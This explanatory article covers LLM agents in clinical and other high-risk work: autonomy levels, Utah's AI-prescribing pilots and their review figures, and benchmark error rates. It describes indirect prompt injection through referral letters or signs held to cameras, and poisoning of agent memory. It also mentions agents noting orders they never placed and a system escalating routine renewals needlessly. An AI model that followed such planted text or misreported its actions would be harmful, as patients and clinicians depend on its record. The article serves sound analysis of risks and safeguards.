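# LLM agents in clinical decision support, video analysis and other high-risk work: uses, errors, attacks and safeguards

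## What are LLM agents, and which high-risk work do they now do?

An LLM agent is a software system in which a large language model (LLM) plans steps, uses other software to carry them out, and uses the results to decide what to do next. An LLM is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text; some versions also take in images, sound or video. Companies have begun to connect agents to patient records, camera footage, brokerage accounts and code repositories, where a model's output can lead to a prescription, a security alert or a trade.

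An LLM agent's work is high-risk, in the everyday sense, when a wrong output can lead to someone being injured, detained, exposed or ruined. The European Union's AI Act uses the term in a narrower legal sense, for categories of system that it defines.

### From chat model to agent

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to give a patient an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the body. She asks a chat model, an LLM that only answers in conversation, for the usual dose. The model replies with a dose and perhaps a warning about weak kidneys. The doctor still has to look up the patient's kidney function, work out whether the usual dose fits, and type the order herself, so she has several chances to notice if the answer was wrong.

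Now suppose the hospital has an agent, and she gives it the same request with the patient's name. The agent looks up the latest blood tests, which show that the patient's kidneys have weakened since last month. It fetches the hospital's dosing guideline, drafts an order for a reduced dose and files it in the electronic health record (EHR), the shared digital file of a patient's notes, results, medicines and orders. Hospitals have long used clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians or patients case-specific information or advice on diagnosis or treatment. This agent also acts on its own advice by filing the order.

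An LLM alone could do none of this, because it only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its answers and keeps the loop running without a person at each turn. It also handles tool calls, which are requests by the model that software carries out, such as reading a record or sending an order. The harness lists the available tools in the model's input. The model then writes a request in a fixed format (fetch the kidney results for this patient), and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The model doesn't access the record directly, because the software executes each request with whatever permissions the hospital has given it.

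Two further parts, retrieval and memory, give the agent information about a particular patient. Retrieval means fetching documents, records or video segments and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This is necessary because the model's training data did not include last night's blood test or this hospital's guideline. Memory is information that the system saves and feeds back later, since an LLM does not by itself carry anything over from one call to the next. It can be the running text of a conversation or a searchable store that the agent reads and updates for months. If the agent has saved a note that this patient tolerates penicillin, the note will come back with every later prescription, even if it is wrong.

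A video agent is an LLM agent that uses tools to search, describe, monitor or answer questions about video. One of these tools is often a video-language model, which takes text and video frames, sometimes with sound, and responds in text, for example by describing a clip. A guard at a railway station might ask the agent to find the man with a red rucksack who crossed platform 4 in the past hour. The agent picks the cameras, fetches the likely segments, runs the video-language model on each, compares the descriptions and sends an alert with a still image to the officers on duty.

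How much of this happens without a person's approval varies from one system to another. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, use a scale of four levels:

- Level 0: the system recommends and takes no action.
- Level 1: it works as a copilot, assisting a human operator.
- Level 2: it carries out parts of a workflow and needs approval at critical points.
- Level 3: it plans and executes from end to end with little or no human intervention.

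The antibiotic agent is at level 2 if the order waits for the doctor's signature and at level 3 if it does not. Shahriar and colleagues stress that the levels describe the authority a system is designed to have, regardless of how capable its model is. The same model can run at level 1 in one hospital and level 3 in another. An owner can therefore raise an agent's authority by changing a setting, and testing the model alone will not reveal the change.

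### Four steps, and who can write to each

Shahriar and colleagues divide an agent's work into a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection. Wang and Saxena (2026) use a coarser division that is more useful for tracing harm, in which an agent reads inputs, decides, acts, and leaves a result where other people and systems read it. Their paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studies trading agents and then restates its threat model for medicine, law and software. The eight-stage loop covers the first three steps but has no separate stage for the last. It follows one agent through its task, but an order in a health record is also read by the pharmacist, the nurse, the next doctor and other software.

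| Step | Antibiotic agent | Station video agent | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads inputs | The request, blood tests, notes, letters, the guideline | The request, frames, sound, captions, camera labels | Patients, outside clinics and authors of medical literature; anyone in view of a camera or able to upload a clip |
| Decides | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, memory | The same | The model's developer, the vendor, the hospital or station; makers of connected tools; earlier users, by way of memory |
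| Acts | An order sent to the ordering system | An alert sent to officers | The model, which fills in the request; administrators, who set permissions; whoever runs the tool |
| Leaves a result | An order and a note in the record | An alert and an entry in the incident log | The agent, and every person or program with write access to the same record or log |

The first row is the most exposed. According to Wang and Saxena, much of what a medical agent reads comes from patients, outside providers and published literature. Litigation is more open to outsiders, because the opposing party produces the documents that a review agent reads. A camera in a public place is even more open, because every passer-by contributes to the input and the operator cannot require them to log in.

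Fewer people can directly edit the material in the second row. But whatever the agent reads in the first step goes into the same model input as its standing instructions, so an outsider may influence the decision without access to the settings. The material in the last row can also become input to the first. Clinicians copy old notes into new ones, and Wang and Saxena point out that copied text can carry an error from visit to visit. An agent that reads the fifth copy can't easily tell that all five come from one mistaken entry.

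### Errors, attacks and what security protects

An error is a wrong output that nobody tried to cause. The antibiotic agent might read a weight in pounds as kilograms, or the station agent might pick out the wrong man with a red rucksack. An attack is an attempt to make the system do something its owner does not want. A patient might alter a referral letter so that the agent renews a sedative, or a thief might wear clothing designed to make the software miss him.

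Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, separate threats that come from flaws inside the agent from those that come from outside adversaries. They add a third class for failures in the exchange between an agent and its tools or other agents, such as a tool call that goes wrong or a false message that spreads. Any of the three could lead to the same overdose for a patient, but the origin affects how researchers can measure the risk. Researchers can estimate an error rate by running an agent on a representative sample of cases. An attacker searches for an input on which the agent fails and reuses it, so a low error rate is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

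Prompt injection, the attack most closely tied to how LLMs work, uses text or other content to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Xu and colleagues trace it to a failure to separate instructions from data. The hospital's standing rules, the doctor's request and the text of a fetched letter all reach the model in one input, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the letter only as data. The injection is direct when the attacker types it. It is indirect when it arrives in material that the model reads for someone else, such as a written sign held up to a camera or a referral letter with a passage aimed at the agent. A doctor who asks for a summary of that letter may never open it and see the passage. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which indirect injection still succeeded against newer models, from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations.

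Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in training data, a document store or an agent's memory to corrupt later outputs. A false dosing article in a hospital's guideline library would affect every patient for whom the agent retrieves it. Mislabelled clips in a training set could teach a video-language model to describe a certain kind of van as empty. An injection takes effect when the model reads it, whereas poisoned material can remain unnoticed for months. The two overlap when an injected instruction leads the agent to save something false in its memory.

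An attacker can do all of this without access to the model's inner workings. Security researchers call access white-box when the attacker has the model's weights (its internal numbers), gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's standing instructions, and black-box when the attacker can only send queries and see the responses. Most of the attacks that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed succeed with black-box access. They also list routes that exist only because the target is an agent: publishing content the agent will retrieve, controlling a tool it calls, writing to its memory, or sending it messages from another agent.

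Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker reached a stated goal. The rate depends heavily on how the study defines that goal. In WASP, a test of web-browsing agents that Wang and Saxena cite, injections partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker ultimately wanted. A study that counts partial successes will therefore report a much higher rate for the same agent than one that counts only completed attacks. Neither rate measures how likely a particular hospital is to be attacked, which depends on how many people try.

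Security specialists sort the damage by three properties that a system should keep:

- Integrity means that information and actions stay correct and free of unauthorised change. A clinical agent breaks it by deleting an allergy from the record, a video agent by leaving a person out of its summary of a night's footage.
- Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the information see it. It fails when an agent sends one patient's results to another, or tells a stranger from doorbell footage when a family leaves home.
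- Availability means that the system works when people need it. A flood of junk messages could stall a clinical agent during a night shift, and a stalled monitoring agent could miss a fall on a ward.

Errors can damage all three as well. A patient whose results go to the wrong inbox loses her privacy even if no one intended it.

### Where agents work now

In clinics, products that draft text are further along than products that act. More than 300 health systems use AI summaries for clinicians and nurses from Epic, an American maker of health-record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Summaries are at level 0. Chart with Art, a charting tool that Epic launched in February 2026, goes further by drafting clinicians' notes and queuing up orders, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare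 reports that it is live in more than 70 specialties. Full autonomy is still only planned, starting with paperwork. According to Epic's *Real results right now*, its billing assistant, Penny, will in time complete coding sessions and appeals against refused claims independently, within limits that each organisation sets.

Research prototypes that use simulated patients already give agents more freedom. Wang and Saxena describe AgentClinic, where agents have tools and a notebook they keep from one patient to the next, and Agent Hospital, where "doctor" agents improve by treating tens of thousands of simulated cases.

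Video agents search stored footage for a person, vehicle or event described in words. They also watch live feeds, raise alerts, and answer questions about long recordings. Their users include security staff, police, and hospitals that monitor patients at risk of falling. Plain-language search is sold commercially, but agents that reason over many hours of video are still mostly at the research stage.

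Lawyers use LLM tools to find precedents, review documents and draft contracts and briefs. Some vendors advertised citations free of hallucinations (invented content stated with confidence). Wang and Saxena cite an evaluation, which predates the current models, in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A drafting agent that can also send e-mail or file with a court could make mistakes that are hard to undo, such as missing a deadline or disclosing privileged papers.

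Software developers use coding agents that read bug reports, change code and run it. Outsiders write many of those bug reports, and other developers use the resulting code in their own products, some of which run in hospitals and banks.

Trading has the clearest first-hand figures. Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agentic trading, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. The second figure counts every tool use, including requests for market data, not just trades. The company also announced a version inside its app, then still "coming soon", in which the customer approves each trade by default but can switch approval off at any time. Switching it off would move the agent from level 2 to level 3. Robinhood's product is ahead of the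 published research. Wang and Saxena checked the released code of seven academic trading designs and found that none could send an order to a market.

The use of agents for payments is at an earlier stage. In May, Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that Robinhood customers would soon be able to have agents buy things on their credit cards. Kirui's *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* (2026) noted that Mastercard and the bank Santander had run a test in which an agent carried out a payment from end to end.

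## What do clinical agents do, and how much may they decide?

Clinical agents answer clinicians' questions, draft notes, propose orders, talk to patients and, in Utah, renew and issue prescriptions. Their authority grows roughly in that order, because clinicians check less and less of the output before it affects a patient.

### From answering to prescribing

When software only informs a clinician, nobody signs off its output. A doctor who reads one of Epic's summaries decides for herself what to do about it, and can open the original notes if something looks wrong. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician must correct and sign. Epic's Chart with Art queues up orders, which also have no effect until the clinician signs them. Her signature matters more on an order than on a note, because a pharmacist or nurse will act on the order within hours.

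In their opinion paper *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) call the distinction between recommending an action and executing it critical. They say current clinical agents mostly do preparatory work, such as fetching records and guidelines, while people make the final decision.

That arrangement is hard to keep once an agent talks to patients, because a nurse can't approve each sentence before the patient hears it. Polaris, a system from the American company Hippocratic AI, phones patients with reminders and checks on them after a hospital stay. The company instead does not let Polaris diagnose or prescribe, and a human nurse can take over a call.

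AMIE, a research system from Google, does attempt diagnosis. In an earlier study, AMIE and primary-care doctors held text-chat consultations with actors playing patients, across 159 scenarios. Specialist doctors rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. The format probably held the doctors back, since few normally work by text chat. The actors also had a prepared history, whereas real patients forget to mention medicines and leave out symptoms. The study is good evidence that AMIE can conduct a consultation, but it could not show whether patients would end up healthier.

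| Use | Example in 2026 | Who approves the output first |
|---|---|---|
| Answering and summarising | Epic's record summaries | No one; the clinician decides whether to rely on it |
| Drafting notes | Epic's Chart with Art | The clinician who signs the note |
| Proposing orders | Epic's Chart with Art | The clinician who signs the order |
| Talking to patients | Polaris | No one; a nurse can take over the call |
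| Renewing prescriptions | Doctronic, in Utah | A physician at first; in later phases, no one |
| Issuing new prescriptions | Nolla Health, in Utah | Physicians at first; in later phases, no one |

In the last two rows, Utah has gone beyond the practice that Dinc and Ardic describe. Doctronic is at level 2 of Shahriar and colleagues' four-level scale while a physician must approve each renewal, and it would reach level 3 when that requirement ends.

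### One renewal, step by step

Doctronic is an American company that has offered a free medical chatbot since 2023. In January 2026 it began handling prescription renewals in Utah under a temporary waiver of the state's licensing rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described this as the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions.

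The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, and covers about 190 drugs. Suppose a man in a rural county has no refills left on metformin, a common diabetes drug that is on the list. His request goes through these steps:

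1. **Identity.** The website tells him that he is dealing with AI and how the company will use his data. He opens an account and proves who he is. At launch this meant a selfie and a photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).
2. **Proof of prescription.** He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is his.
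3. **Medication history.** The system queries Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case, which means passing it to a physician.
4. **Interview.** The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It also asks about recent changes in his health and whether he has had the blood tests that go with the drug.
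5. **Decision.** The system compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It can draft a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalate. It may not change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.
6. **Approval.** In the first phase, a physician licensed in Utah reviews the renewal before it goes out.
7. **Dispensing.** The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label showing that an AI system generated it. A pharmacist with doubts can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

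Doctronic's original workflow neither reads the patient's EHR nor writes to it, unlike the hospital agent in the antibiotic example. The agreement exempts the company's AI from the telehealth rule that a provider must create a medical record and make it available to the patient, although the company logs each decision for later review. The man's own doctor may therefore learn of the renewal only from pharmacy data.

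The missing record matters most if his health has changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that an EHR may contain but Surescripts does not reliably show: laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, drug reactions, and hospital letters. A hospital may have stopped a drug that still appears active in the dispensing data. If the man's kidney function has declined since his last prescription, the system depends on him to know and report it.

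### The first five months

The agreement reduces physician review over three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, they review every decision, but only after the prescription has gone out. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% would reach patients without a physician having read them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. The agreement allows the Office's director to amend the protocol in writing, so the plan may have changed. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in the first phase.

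The state published results from the first five months in May, as percentages. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the same main figures, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information | 65 |
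| System escalated the request | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Physician found it overcautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. After this step, at least one of the two physicians had accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Per 1,000 requests, the second physician accepted about 43 of the 65 doubtful renewals, leaving about 22 in doubt. This second review could only raise the acceptance rate, because nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician had accepted. Any that the first physician had accepted too leniently would still count as accepted.

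Fierce Healthcare warned that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. If 250 patients had made one request each, for example, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, and, allowing only for chance, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between roughly 87% and 95%. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The results were also less favorable than the figure cited at launch. In January, a state spokesperson told Axios that, according to Doctronic's data, the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state gives a similar figure, 99.2%, from a study that the company's two founders co-wrote. That study compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. In the same study,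 the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases.

Overcaution also made 87 in every 1,000 patients wait for a physician who then found the escalation unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The Office welcomed the overcaution for now and, according to TechTarget, said of any reduction that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". A lower threshold would probably let through some renewals that needed further review as well as the harmless ones. The five-month figures would then no longer describe the system in use, and reviewers would have to measure agreement again. In a commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford said that once an institution has accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than at first.

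### Why agreement is not a health outcome

The reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the man with diabetes doesn't mention a kidney problem, the system may recommend metformin and the physician may agree. The case then counts as a success even if the drug harms him. Conversely, a physician may ask for a blood test that turns out normal, and the case counts as a disagreement although the renewal was safe.

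According to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences of opinion among physicians. Agreement doesn't establish that the shared opinion was right, particularly when everyone worked from the same incomplete history.

A percentage also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a vitamin or a blood thinner. Doctronic did grade its disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. None rated higher than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Office's web page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to the page, which dates from about three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse.

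A clean record over a few hundred patients can't rule out rare harm. If the true chance of serious harm is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, the conventional upper limit on the rate of harm when none has been seen. After 250 patients the limit is 12 in 1,000. After 1,250, the planned end of phase two, it is about 2 in 1,000. These limits assume that someone would notice and report each harm. In phase one they also apply to the AI together with a physician, so they reveal little about the safety of the AI alone.

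Measuring outcomes would require researchers to follow patients for months, count events such as bleeds and hospital admissions, and compare the counts with those for similar patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way. A study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, compared patient visits with and without an AI assistant. In Utah the comparison could favour the agent, because some patients would otherwise run out of medicine. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. If he is right, even an agent somewhat less careful than a good doctor might prevent more harm than it causes. Nobody has shown this for Doctronic, and the Office acknowledges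 on its page that it has no robust evidence of benefit.

The order of the phases makes the gap more serious, because the state could relax physician review based on how often physicians agree with the system, before it knows how patients fared. The agreement's benchmarks for phase one are the approval rate, agreement with physicians and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add the rate at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, then customer satisfaction and speed. None of these is a health outcome. The company must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but clinical outcomes are otherwise considered only in an annual review in phase three.

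### The medical board's objection

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because the prescriber has to reconsider the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this review, the board said, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

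Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months. He also said the blood thinners on Doctronic's list can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to support strong safeguards and physician oversight.

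The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They concluded that the pilot already met the standard of care. They also cited the company's monthly reports and the state's power to modify or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to review the data with them. The Office later set up a joint working group with the board.

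The reply is persuasive about phase one, but the board's main worry was renewal without a doctor's assessment, which the later phases are designed to allow. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state says the system must prove consistently safe before it enters those phases, which again depends on the agreement figures.

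The Office's memorandum of 6 May deals more directly with what a prescriber needs to know. It considers requiring EHR access, or failing that a free video appointment, for every renewal. The Office decided against a strict rule, partly because it would shut out patients who have no regular doctor, by one estimate 22% of Utah's adults. The Office also noted that ordinary practice is often no better informed, since pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records and busy clinics approve many renewals with little individual review. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take the appointment, and record the reason when they decline.

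The memorandum acknowledges many of the objections to this comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past records are also most useful in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The Office replies that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most. The list only partly supports this, because it includes metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant.

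The Office did propose tighter limits on some of the riskier drugs:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and others of its class.
- Before renewing any of three blood-thinning drugs, it should ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any positive answer should send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician.
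- It should never renew short, tapering courses of steroids on its own, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

These rules act as a control outside the model if ordinary software enforces them, for instance by blocking a renewal when no laboratory result is on file. They are weaker if they exist only as instructions to the chatbot. Accounts differ on how many drugs the state has since cut from the list. The state's slides mention one, HealthDay (2026) mentions two, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions several, including one for irregular heartbeat.

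### The October pilots

On 5 October Utah announced three more clinical pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out their terms. August AI's system will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic's does. It checks requests against Surescripts and screens for drug interactions and suicide risk. Expect Fitness's system assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire about pelvic-floor problems and drafts a home exercise plan. Licensed professionals review the output of both systems at first, and HealthDay reports that each company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce that oversight. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a further pilot by a company called Legion and says two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have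 signed on.

Nolla Health's pilot formally gives software the most authority, because the software issues first prescriptions. A patient with mild to moderate acne photographs her face from five angles and fills in a medical history. The app scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A clinician's name appears on the prescription, although no clinician wrote it. A system with more authority can still do less harm. The likely side effects here are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake would usually do less damage than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

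Physician review decreases in stages here too. For the first 100 patients, physicians check prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400, a physician reviews them weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. Nolla met with the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

To move to the next phase, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss no "hard stops", cases in which a patient does not qualify for the drug and the app must escalate immediately. Doctronic, which works under a different agreement, had 91% agreement with its first reviewers and 97% when second opinions were counted, so it would fail a 95% test by the first measure and pass by the second. Such a threshold therefore means little until the state specifies whose agreement counts.

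The hard-stop rule is a better test of safety because it separates the dangerous cases instead of averaging them with routine ones. But dangerous cases may be rare, which weakens the test. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that misses a quarter of such cases on average would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

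## How often do clinical agents err when nobody attacks them?

The Utah figures measure only how often physicians agreed with a system on one narrow task. For broader clinical work, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test cases that experts prepare with a scoring key. In a demanding benchmark from May 2026, the best model completed fewer than half the tasks. Yet in a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans than clinicians without one. These results are compatible because an agent fails a long benchmark task if it misses any part of it, whereas the assistant in Kenya only had to catch some of what a clinician had missed.

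### Four kinds of failure

A system gives wrong advice when it recommends something that specialists would reject. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug given by infusion. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. When the researchers asked whether she could continue treatment, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing with a slower infusion and preventive medicines. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

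An omitted step is harder to notice, because everything in the answer may be correct. A system might recommend the right antibiotic for a urinary infection but fail to mention that the patient should come back if she develops a fever.

An agent takes a wrong action in the EHR when it changes the record in a way that doesn't fit the patient's needs, or reports a change it didn't make. For example, it may order the wrong dose, or write in its note that the patient is starting a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, without creating the order. The next doctor to read the note will assume that the patient is taking the statin.

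An agent can also repeat a false statement that was already in the record. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one invented recommendation to each. In one summary, the invented recommendation was that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk. A model that repeats this advice misinforms the doctor, even though it copies the record accurately.

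Researchers can find wrong advice and omissions by grading a model's text, but to find a wrong action they have to inspect the record after the agent has finished. To measure how often false statements carry over, they have to know which statements are false, so they usually plant false ones themselves.

### Wrong and incomplete advice

Wu and colleagues built the NOHARM benchmark from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The benchmark has 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians independently rated every action for benefit and harm. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most serious rating. The researchers then tested 20 LLMs and four commercial tools that search medical literature before they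 answer.

The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four tools that search the literature had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a doctor who checks only whether each recommendation is correct would miss most of them. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system's advice, but a patient's realistic alternative is usually a doctor's own plan.

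The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a primary-care doctor might arrange without being told. But omissions persisted when the researchers asked for a complete plan, so the wording of the question does not fully explain them.

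All the models also did worse on cases altered in ways that should have made no difference. For each case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that left the right advice unchanged. A hospital that tests an agent on only one tidy version of each case will therefore overestimate how well it performs.

Automated grading is generally a weak point of such tests. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different LLMs used as judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores. Wu and colleagues gave their grader the easier job of matching each piece of advice to a fixed list that physicians had already rated. On 1,410 such judgements, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

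*No-Harm-Jury* also cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patient questions were unsafe. These percentages are not directly comparable with NOHARM's because the cases and the definition of harm are different. Patients are less likely than doctors to recognise a bad answer.

### When the agent works in the record

*MedAgentBench* (2025) was the first widely used test of agents in a simulated EHR. Clinicians wrote 300 tasks in ten categories, and the agents worked on the records of 100 patients. Most tasks needed only one operation, such as looking up a laboratory value or placing an order. *MedAgentBench* tested 12 models from around the beginning of 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and concluded that none was ready to serve as a highly reliable agent.

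According to *Medmarks* (2026), a second version of MedAgentBench revised the standing instructions, added tools for calculation and formatting, and gave the agent a memory that gains a new instruction after every failure. These changes improve the harness around the model. The memory probably helps more in the test than it would in a hospital, because the 300 tasks follow a few patterns and the agent is told when it has failed, whereas hospital staff may not notice a failure for weeks.

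Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) set much longer tasks in *PhysicianBench*. They adapted 100 real consultations from 21 specialties, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the resulting tasks. An agent has to search the patient's record, interpret what it finds, create orders or referrals, and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints in total. Software checks whether the right orders exist in the record, and LLM judges grade much of the reasoning and writing. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

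The researchers ran 12 models three times each. These are the results for the four best and for the strongest model with openly available weights:

| Model | Completed in one attempt, on average | Completed at least once in three | Completed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13% |
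| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in detail and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. The models usually understood the problem but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 therefore did not necessarily endanger the patient in the 54% of attempts it failed. NOHARM shows the same pattern, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both benchmarks come largely from Stanford consultations and reward completeness.

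On average across the 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and 19% involved actions in the record. The most common action failure in the two models was a missing order, where the agent described the right step in its note but never ordered it. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart. It said one patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better, which suggests that part of its lead came from reading more of the record. These scores are from the spring of 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

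### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates add up. Suppose that an agent needs ten steps to prepare a prescription and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten steps are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About 18 of every 100 prescriptions would contain at least one error. Tasks in PhysicianBench average 27 tool calls, and the chance of completing that many steps without an error would fall to 58%.

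In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that overlooks a kidney result may then choose the wrong dose, order the wrong follow-up test and write a misleading note. Liu and colleagues traced most of the documentation failures they examined to cascades like this. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the share of faultless tasks could range from 80%, if no task contained more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks. When errors cluster, fewer patients are affected, but each of them faces several mistakes that appear to confirm one another.

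A mistaken step also does not necessarily ruin the task. An agent that searches for the wrong test can see that the result is empty and search again. Dinc and Ardic argue that clinical agents often fail in how they manage the work, for example by stopping too early, using the wrong tool or not reporting that something is unclear. A test of single answers would not detect these failures.

Rerunning the whole task helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. With a 46.3% chance of success per attempt, GPT-5.5 would then have completed about 85% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but it completed only 57%. It failed the other 43% all three times, presumably because it kept missing the same thing. Retries are good for correcting random slips, but they can't supply knowledge or judgement that the model lacks.

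Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which attempt was right. The benchmark has a scoring key, and each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the record. In a hospital, the first attempt may already have sent an order to the pharmacy, and a second could send a duplicate.

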